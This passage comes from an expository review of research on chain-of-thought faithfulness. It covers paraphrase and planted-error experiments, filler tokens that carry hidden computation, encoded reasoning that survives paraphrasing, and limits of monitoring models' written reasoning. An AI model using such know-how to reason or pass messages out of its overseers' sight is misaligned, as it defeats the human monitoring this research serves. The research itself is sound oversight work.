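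"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" reports that accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost every task, however much of the opening of the written reasoning was reworded. The paper concludes that the phrasing is unlikely to be responsible for the gain from reasoning.

The result is informative for the algebra problems, where reasoning had raised accuracy by 15 points, but not for the easy science questions, where it had added less than one point and left almost no gain for rewording to remove. Because the model wrote the remaining sentences itself, it could also have put any hidden information back.

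Some codes would survive even a complete paraphrase. In the earlier example of a program that adds 10 to every Catalan number it writes, a careful paraphraser would keep the altered numbers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing by a language model can't reliably remove every kind of encoded content.

### Seven edits to a model's own reasoning

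Von Recum and colleagues compared seven edits. Four were the false steps, invented facts, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs described earlier. The other three were a correct next step from a different model, the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.

The researchers made each edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the text, and deleted everything after the edit. The model then continued from there eight times. The problems came from competition mathematics, science and logic, and every model had originally solved all of them.

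Paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently of the seven edits. The table gives results for five models on the mathematics problems. Both accuracy figures are for edits made 10% of the way through.

| Model | Correct after rewording | Correct after a wrong step | Change in length after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.3% | 98.8% | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.9% | 91.7% | −61% |
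| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 80.4% | 99.1% | +238% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 99.4% | −44% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.5% | 99.3% | −22% |

For the first three models, rewording correct reasoning did more damage than adding a false step to it. That would be very surprising if the models used only the meaning of the text and the paraphrases had preserved that meaning.

Either edit had little effect on EXAONE and QwQ. Their stability under rewording is consistent with using the opening's meaning and correcting the wrong step, but also with not using the opening at all.

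### Did the paraphrase remove style or content?

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the losses to missing expressions of doubt. They had a language model pick out sentences indicating that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material, such as "Wait, no." These made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning, but only 6.8% in the reworded text and 7.6% in the 20 sentences that followed it. Other edits made doubt more common. On this account, the models continued in the more confident style of the paraphrase, checked their work less and finished too early.

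Finishing early can't be the full explanation. QwQ's reasoning became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while Nemotron's became more than three times as long and its accuracy still fell well below its accuracy after a wrong step. Fewer checks might still have hurt Nemotron, but the length of its reasoning isn't evidence of that.

Whether style explains the effect depends on how well the paraphrases kept the meaning. The paraphraser had instructions to preserve every piece of information. GPT-5.1 compared 100 pairs of texts from each subject and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent. But a sentence like "Wait, that's wrong" withdraws a claim, so deleting it changes the content as well as the tone. The researchers themselves define doubt by what a sentence says about the earlier reasoning, not by how it sounds.

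One of their examples shows a smaller change of the same kind. The original text, about an unknown two-digit number, includes the thought "maybe there's a simpler way to think about it". The paraphrase replaces this with "for simplicity, we can directly use *N* in our calculations." This turns an open question into a decision, although a judge looking for the same mathematical steps could reasonably call the two versions equivalent.

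The losses therefore show that models can be sensitive to parts of the text that a summary of the mathematics would leave out, but they don't establish that wording matters when meaning stays fixed.

On the logic problems, the researchers also tried adding the word "Wait" after each edit. After early rewording, this raised the share of problems on which most continuations were correct by an average of 3 percentage points. It helped about as much after a Wikipedia paragraph, so the benefit was not specific to text that no longer expressed doubt. After late rewording, adding "Wait" made almost no difference.

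A better test would use two edited versions of the same text. The first would reword the reasoning but keep every doubt and retraction, and the second would delete them but leave the other words unchanged. If accuracy fell with only one version, the cause would be the new wording in the first case and the missing doubts and retractions in the second.

Wording can affect the answer without carrying a hidden code. For example, a confident opening may lead the model to write fewer checks, which may then change the answer. Lanham and colleagues mentioned a similar idea, that cautious-sounding text makes a model imitate a more careful writer. They did not test it because Wei and colleagues had already found evidence against it. Both studies used models that wrote short reasoning when prompted, which probably contained much less self-correction than the long texts of later reasoning models.

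Another result makes a private code less likely. When QwQ-32B continued reasoning started by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of its continuations were correct on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own reasoning. QwQ evidently did not need an opening in its own words, though it may have solved many of the problems from scratch.

### What a row of dots can compute

Lanham and colleagues used filler to test whether extra computation alone explained the gain from reasoning. They replaced the whole reasoning text with dots, varying the number from zero up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on two, perhaps because the model had seldom seen long rows of dots in training. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5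 or Claude 2.

These results did not show whether transformers are unable to use filler or had just not learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use it. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter transformer on a task called 3SUM. Given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the model must determine whether any three entries add up to a multiple of 10 in each digit column. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

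One way to solve the problem is to add every pair of entries, then look for a third entry that completes each sum. The sums don't depend on each other, so the network can work on a different pair at each dot. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. A model trained to answer directly was right 66% of the time, close to guessing.

The model learned this only when half of its training examples had dots and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out. When all the examples had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. When each step in the written examples depended on earlier results, as steps in ordinary reasoning usually do, the model gained nothing from dots in eight of nine training runs.

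Dots also can't replace reasoning on every problem. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a very large number of dots. If the standard conjectures hold, dots therefore can't replace the written positions a model uses to follow the ball under the cups.

### Recent models that benefit from filler

Some newer models benefit from filler text without any special training. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, or from 1 to 100 after each arithmetic problem.

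| Model | Competition, no filler | Competition, filler | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 14.3% |

For Opus 4.5, dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem several times all worked about as well as counting. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the model might be reacting to the instruction saying it would have extra space to process the problem. When Greenblatt kept that instruction but removed the filler, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither, so the gain came from the tokens themselves. It is less clear what they helped with, since both sets of problems involved a lot of arithmetic.

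Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points. Their results depended much more on the choice of filler than Greenblatt's did. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the kinds of filler that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy on the same task from about 90% to nearly zero. The model had begun writing long outputs instead of short answers, so filler can change how a model responds as well as how much it computes.

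Even when filler improves accuracy, that does not prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, so the model could not have been multiplying the numbers at those tokens. The filler still improved accuracy on multiplication without worked examples. They suggest that the filler may instead have changed the positions of later tokens or the way the model distributed its attention.

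### Calculations at the dots

In other cases, models do work on the question while processing filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On short systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model was using the filler to process the question.

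Brauer and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the dots affected the answer. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts and put 100 dots after each. They replaced the activations at one question's dots with the activations at the other question's dots.

The other question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer outright 13% of the time. The original question was still in the text, so the model had conflicting information, and it would have been surprising if it had switched answers every time.

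The effect also depended on which dots' activations the researchers replaced. In questions that added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, they could read the two facts from the activations at different dots. Replacing the activations at the 12 positions where the first fact was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of replacing them all. Replacing those at the other 41 had little effect. This is good evidence that the dots held intermediate results that the model used, although the text contained no trace of them.

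### From filler to ordinary reasoning

These experiments show that computation can improve an answer without meaningful text, but not that ordinary written reasoning works this way. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, while writing up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning raised it to 90.6%. The gain from counting was therefore about an eighth of the gain from reasoning. The comparison is rough because the reasoning could be much longer than the filler, but counting to 3,000 did not close the gap, with accuracy at 50.2%.

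The model also seems to calculate differently with filler than with written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's activations as it solved systems of equations. With no filler, the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers, just before the answer. With dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared shortly before the model wrote it. So the dots seem to give the model more room to do the calculation it would otherwise do in a single pass, while written reasoning lets it take one step at a time. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, on one task, and do not claim that the two methods are fundamentally different.

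A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing out a count of 25 tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. Some sentences in ordinary reasoning might help in the same way, by giving the network time to calculate something they don't mention.

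It is hard to tell how much of the benefit of ordinary reasoning comes from such calculations. If a model writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 affects what the network computes at the next few tokens, and that computation affects what it writes next. Replacing the line with dots removes the written number and also changes the computation that depended on it. The loss of accuracy therefore reflects both changes, and subtracting the gain from filler would not separate them.

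## Does dependence fall as accuracy rises?

As models improve, they can answer more questions directly, so writing out their reasoning helps them less. Lanham and colleagues predicted that larger models would therefore rely on their reasoning less. They tested this on a series of models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

Repeating all the cuts and planted mistakes on every model would have taken a lot of computing, so "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" instead measures how often a model's direct answer matches its answer after reasoning. This simpler measure is the early-answering test with all the reasoning cut.

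### The 2023 result on model size

On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On six of them, it did so more often than any other model, including the smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not make use of reasoning, since it raised their accuracy little or not at all.

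The researchers then varied the difficulty directly, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 two- or three-digit numbers. The two answers agreed more often in larger models and, for a given model, on easier sums. They concluded that only models of a certain capability level, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. Someone who needs a faithful explanation might therefore do better with a less capable model.

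The researchers justified the simpler measure by noting that it ranked the eight tasks in much the same order as the cuts and planted mistakes had. But they made that comparison on a single model, so it doesn't show that the measures would also rank models of different sizes in the same order, and they did not plant mistakes in the smaller models' reasoning to check.

### Correcting for favourite letters

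In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. These were Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion). The measure they took over is

agreement = questions with the same answer with and without reasoning ÷ all questions

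A model can give the same answer with and without written reasoning because it favors one answer letter, so high agreement isn't always a sign of post-hoc reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues had read it. On easy science questions, the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer both ways every time, but it was right only 23% of the time because it nearly always chose the same letter. It scored 100% on the standard version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which lists the correct option first. When the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

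To correct for such habits, they had each model answer directly twice, the second time with the options shuffled, and recorded how often it chose the same letter. They then calculated

corrected agreement = agreement ÷ share of questions with the same letter after shuffling

A model that always picks A gets 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% ÷ 25%, which is also 1. A model that is always right has 100% agreement, but the correct option keeps its letter only about 25% of the time, so the model gets about 4.

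Before the correction, agreement in the Pythia models fell and then rose with size, as in the 2023 experiment, but it started rising at about 1 billion parameters rather than 13 billion. The correction removed most of this pattern. In the Llama 2 models, agreement rose with size with or without the correction. The three Llama 2 models and FLAN-UL2 were the only ones that beat guessing on every benchmark, so Bentham and colleagues replicated the rise among models that could do the tasks, but mainly within one family.

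They also compared agreement with accuracy across all the models and tasks. A straight line accounted for almost none of the variation in the uncorrected figures (R² = 0.025), but about three-quarters after the correction (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so closely linked to accuracy can measure faithfulness well. If it did, every model that solved a task well would have to be reasoning differently from what it wrote.

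Some of that correlation comes from the correction, because dividing by the same-letter rate raises the scores of accurate models. But the correction can't explain all of it. The correlation was even stronger (R² = 0.86) in another version, where the researchers avoided the division by listing the options in one order for the direct answer and another for the reasoned one.

### Why agreement follows accuracy

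Let *p* be a model's accuracy when it answers directly and *q* its accuracy with reasoning. When both answers to a question are correct, they are the same answer. They can differ only if at least one is wrong, which happens on at most (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*) of the questions. Therefore

agreement ≥ *p* + *q* − 1

There is also an upper limit, because accuracy can't rise or fall unless some answers change:

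agreement ≤ 1 − |*p* − *q*|

In the 2023 experiments, the largest model scored 96% on the easy science questions both with and without reasoning, so at most 8% of its answers could have differed between the two conditions, however much it relied on its reasoning. On the algebra problems, it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so at least 15% of its answers must have differed, and all of them could have.

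The limits suggest a fairer way to read the Llama 2 results. The table uses the figures Bentham and colleagues report for two sets of school science questions, one easy and one harder. The fifth column is (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*), and the last column is the fourth divided by the fifth.

| Questions and model size | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning | Answers that changed | Most that could change | Changed, as a share of the most possible |
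|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 7 billion | 75.4% | 72.8% | 24% | 52% | 46% |
| Easy, 13 billion | 83.5% | 83.1% | 17% | 33% | 51% |
| Easy, 70 billion | 92.4% | 91.8% | 8% | 16% | 51% |
| Harder, 7 billion | 57.6% | 58.4% | 33% | 84% | 40% |
| Harder, 13 billion | 63.4% | 67.0% | 29% | 70% | 42% |
| Harder, 70 billion | 76.7% | 76.6% | 24% | 47% | 51% |

On the easy questions, the largest model changed its answer a third as often as the smallest. But it had far fewer wrong answers to change, and its changes were a slightly larger share of the maximum possible. The last column shows no fall with size, though its small differences mean little because the models did not all answer the same number of questions. On the algebra problems, where none of the three models scored above 36%, agreement did not rise with size, going from 46% to 40% to 39%.

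Agreement therefore measures how much a model needs its reasoning on a particular set of questions, not how much the model uses that reasoning. Suppose Reliant, the hypothetical model whose answers often changed when an experimenter deleted its reasoning, learned to answer most of its 1,000 questions directly but kept using its reasoning as before. It would then have become Backup. Replacement text would still steer 850 of its answers, but deletion would change only 30 instead of 550, so its dependence would seem to have collapsed.

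Real models can show the same difference. On Cox and colleagues' questions about anachronisms, misleading reasoning changed far more answers than removing the reasoning did. The 2023 result is good evidence that larger models need their reasoning less on a fixed set of tasks. To find out whether they also use it less, researchers have to change what the reasoning implies.

### Planted reasoning in twelve open models

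Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models and kept only the cases where the planted text and the model's own reasoning led to different conclusions.

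A model passes on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. Its ordinary output is consistent, meaning that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
2. Its output after the planted text is consistent in the same sense.
3. The planted text changes the conclusion of either its later reasoning or its answer.

The models passed 50.3% of the time overall, ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy and pass rate after adjusting for differences between models and between tasks (correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

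That result leaves open whether better models depend less on their reasoning, because adjusting for differences between models removes the comparison between more and less accurate ones. The adjusted result shows only whether a model's dependence score is unusually high or low on the tasks where it is unusually accurate. Comparing models of different sizes within a family is a more direct test, and the researchers tested four such pairs.

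| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B | 42.0% | 32B | 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 61.4% | 32B | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8B | 58.5% | 70B | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 32.1% | 120B | 27.5% |

The score rose with model size in two families and fell in two others. The largest difference, in Qwen3, is weak evidence about causal influence because nearly half of the smaller model's failures came from inconsistencies in its ordinary output, before anything was planted.

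Training had a more consistent effect. Han and colleagues compared versions of two seven-billion-parameter models after different stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
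| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 10 to 14 percentage points. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers can produce written reasoning that has no effect on the answer, which would fit the argument from training.

But the third condition allows a simpler explanation, which is that any training that makes models better at catching mistakes will lower the score. Suppose the planted text says that 23 − 20 = 4. A model passes if it continues "4 + 6 = 10" and answers 10. It fails if it writes "wait, 23 − 20 is 3" and gives its original answer of 9, even though it clearly read the planted text and responded to it.

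The reasons for MiMo's failures suggest that this matters. In the version with both kinds of training, about 37% of all cases failed because the planted text changed neither conclusion, compared with 16% in the version with reinforcement learning only. Inconsistent output after the planted text caused fewer failures in the version with both, at about 15% compared with 22%. The version with both therefore scored lower because of unchanged conclusions, some of which may be open corrections. The comparison is indirect, since neither version is the one with fine-tuning only.

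The differences between subjects also fit the explanation that models often corrected the planted flaw. Scores were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a model can check a step and find it definitely wrong, and highest for legal questions (70%), where a flawed argument may still be defensible.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each sentence in a model's reasoning, they removed only that sentence, gave the model the question with the rest, and checked whether its answer changed. They also gave the model the question with that sentence alone. The table shows the results for labelling film reviews as positive or negative and for solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

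| Model | Reviews: removals that changed the answer | Reviews: single sentences that gave the same answer | Mathematics: removals that changed the answer | Mathematics: single sentences that gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
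| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that the exceptions are models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues found nearly the opposite about training, though the two teams measured different things.

The high figures are hard to believe. A review has only two possible labels, so a model guessing at random would repeat its earlier answer half the time. When o4-mini had the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its answer 1.6% of the time, which is too low to come from guessing. More likely, many of its replies contained no label that the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers.

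A similar fault affected an earlier version of the results. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the program misread Claude Opus's answers, so 73% of removals seemed to change them. After Basu and Chakraborty fixed the program, the figure was 3.5%.

The same doubt applies to some of the direct answers Basu and Chakraborty report. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 3% of reviews correctly when it had to answer directly, and 0% under three other prompts. A model that couldn't tell good reviews from bad ones would still get about half of them right, so these scores may not mean, as Basu and Chakraborty conclude, that Kimi-K2.5 cannot do the task without reasoning.

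Their claim about training also relies partly on a guess. They acknowledge that they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without reinforcement learning based on its behaviour, and that its developer, xAI, has not said how it trained the model. It therefore can't be independent evidence that training explains behaviour.

### Whether single removals can find redundant steps

The low figures are easier to accept, because the program can count an answer as repeated only if it has read one. They show that no single sentence was necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that the reasoning had no causal role. The question was still in the prompt, and GPT-5.4 needs little help to classify a review that calls a film "very, very slow" as negative.

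The test can also miss dependence when sentences repeat each other. Suppose a model writes six sentences of reasoning, and two of them state the same result, which it needs. Removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. Removing any of the other four doesn't change it either. The test therefore gives 0%, although the model could not answer if both sentences that state the result were removed.

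Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this objection. They argue that if a model has *k* separate routes to its answer, removing one sentence can disrupt at most one of them, so at most 1/*k* of removals should change the answer. On the reviews, removals changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time. They infer that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for such a simple question.

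The inequality sets an upper limit on *k*, not a lower one. If 0.1% is no more than 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1,000, and two routes would be enough. When either of two routes can supply the answer, removing a sentence from one of them never changes the answer.

Another of their experiments fits the idea that the sentences were redundant. They wrote artificial reviews, some with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models with low scores on ordinary reviews, removing a sentence changed the answer 3% to 18% of the time with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues. Losing one sentence can change the answer when the sentences conflict, but it makes little difference when the rest all support the same answer.

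Removing several sentences at once can reveal dependence that removing one at a time misses. An appendix to *ICE* (2026), a paper on testing explanations, proposes giving the model random subsets of the steps. In the example with six sentences, removing three at random takes out both important ones in 4 of the 20 possible combinations, so the answer would change in a fifth of the runs. With single removals, it never changes. Removing sentences still can't detect that a model like Backup uses the text, because Backup can answer with all six gone. Only replacing the sentences with different text would show that it uses them.

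Zhao and colleagues' score handles redundancy better because it also measures each step's effect when the earlier steps contain errors. Larger models generally had higher scores, and a smaller share of their steps had almost no effect, which is evidence against the idea that dependence simply falls with capability. The trend was irregular, since Nemotron3-Super, with 120 billion parameters, had the highest average, above the much larger Kimi-K2.6.

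### What current models can answer directly

How much models need their written reasoning seems to be changing quickly. The AI safety group Redwood Research measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and knowledge, among other subjects. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, without written reasoning, its horizon was about three minutes. The horizon for direct answers has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

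At that rate, a model released six months after GPT-5.5 would manage a little over four minutes. Many people could solve a typical GSM8K problem in less time. So benchmarks that once required written steps may now mainly test how a model uses reasoning it doesn't need. Agreement on them would then rise even if models used their written reasoning exactly as before.

A model with a 50% success rate still fails half the time. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got more than half of a set of fairly easy competition problems wrong when it had to answer directly. Such failures are more likely on longer problems, and people now give models work that takes far longer than three minutes.

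Redwood Research suggests that AI companies track the direct time horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it in text. It is a lower bound because a model may be able to do more reasoning while writing other text, as it can when writing filler.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot edit

The most capable models are the hardest to test. To plant reasoning in a model, an experimenter has to insert text that the model will continue as its own. The companies that sell access to closed models usually prevent this, sometimes by attaching a digital signature to the reasoning so that their systems can detect any change.

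Han and colleagues tried a workaround on mathematics problems, presenting the flawed reasoning as an earlier message from the model and asking it to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87% of the time and GPT-5.1 passed 13%. But GPT-5.1 often described the planted text as the user's reasoning and criticised it. Its low score therefore reflects how it responds to mistakes it attributes to someone else, which may be quite different from how it uses its own reasoning. Han and colleagues left both results out of their main comparison.

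Other companies hide the reasoning or show only a summary. The summary depends on the original reasoning, but the original answer did not depend on the summary. Editing the summary and giving it back to the model therefore can't show what effect the hidden reasoning had on that answer.

This also limits what removing sentences can show about a model such as o4-mini. OpenAI does not reveal its raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty could remove sentences only from the explanation in its visible response. Each time they asked for a new answer, the model could produce new hidden reasoning. If its answer stayed the same, that reasoning might have replaced what they had removed.

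Outsiders can add a hint to the question and measure its total effect on a closed model's answer. Where a service lets them switch reasoning off, they can also compare accuracy with and without it to measure how much the model needs reasoning. Neither test measures how much the written reasoning controls the answer, which requires access that usually only the developer has.

### A fair comparison

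A few experiments on open models have measured how much the written reasoning controls the answer at more than one model size, with mixed results. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-32B was much less likely than smaller Qwen models to copy a wrong answer line. In the tests by Somov and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model followed edited marks more often than the smallest, but followed edited program values less often.

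Difficulty could explain that contrast, since a large model can run a short program directly but may still need to count the marks. Boppana and colleagues' results also varied with question difficulty. If an experiment gives every model the same problems, those problems are easier for the more capable models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of difficulty.

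The solution is to adjust the problems so that they are equally hard for each model. Addition would work well because an experimenter can make the sums as long as necessary. The figures here are invented.

| Direct accuracy | Sums for the small model | Sums for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 numbers | 8 numbers |
| 50% | 4 numbers | 12 numbers |
| 10% | 8 numbers | 16 numbers |

If both models add 8 numbers, the small one is right 10% of the time without reasoning and the large one 90%. The large model will then give the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than the small one, for the arithmetical reason given above. Comparing the models along a row of the table avoids this problem.

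The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Measure each model's direct accuracy on sums of every length, and choose lengths that match, as in the table.
2. Keep only lengths at which both models are nearly always right with reasoning.
3. Change one partial total in the reasoning, carry the change through every later line, and remove any line that states the final answer. The text should imply one particular wrong total.
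4. Force an answer in some runs, and let the model continue reasoning in others.
5. Record how often the model gives the implied total, and subtract how often it gives that total after its own unaltered reasoning.

The result measures control and, unlike agreement, has no built-in link to accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time could give the implied wrong total in anything from none to nearly all of the altered runs.

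Two differences between the models would remain. The large model's sums are longer, so it has more lines in which to notice a mistake. The experimenter could reduce this difference by giving it fewer numbers with more digits. The large model may also be better at spotting errors of any kind. The experimenter could separately ask both models to find the planted errors, then compare control only for errors that they find equally often. Choosing models from one family with the same kind of training would also help, since reinforcement learning may affect the result as much as size does.

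If the large model gave the implied total less often than the small model in every row, its answers would depend less on its reasoning even when both models needed the reasoning equally. If the two models gave it equally often, the fall that Lanham and colleagues found could come entirely from testing models of different ability on the same questions. If the reasoning had strong control over both models' answers in the bottom row and weak control in the top row, dependence would fall as a model learned to answer a given problem directly, and return when the model was given a harder one.
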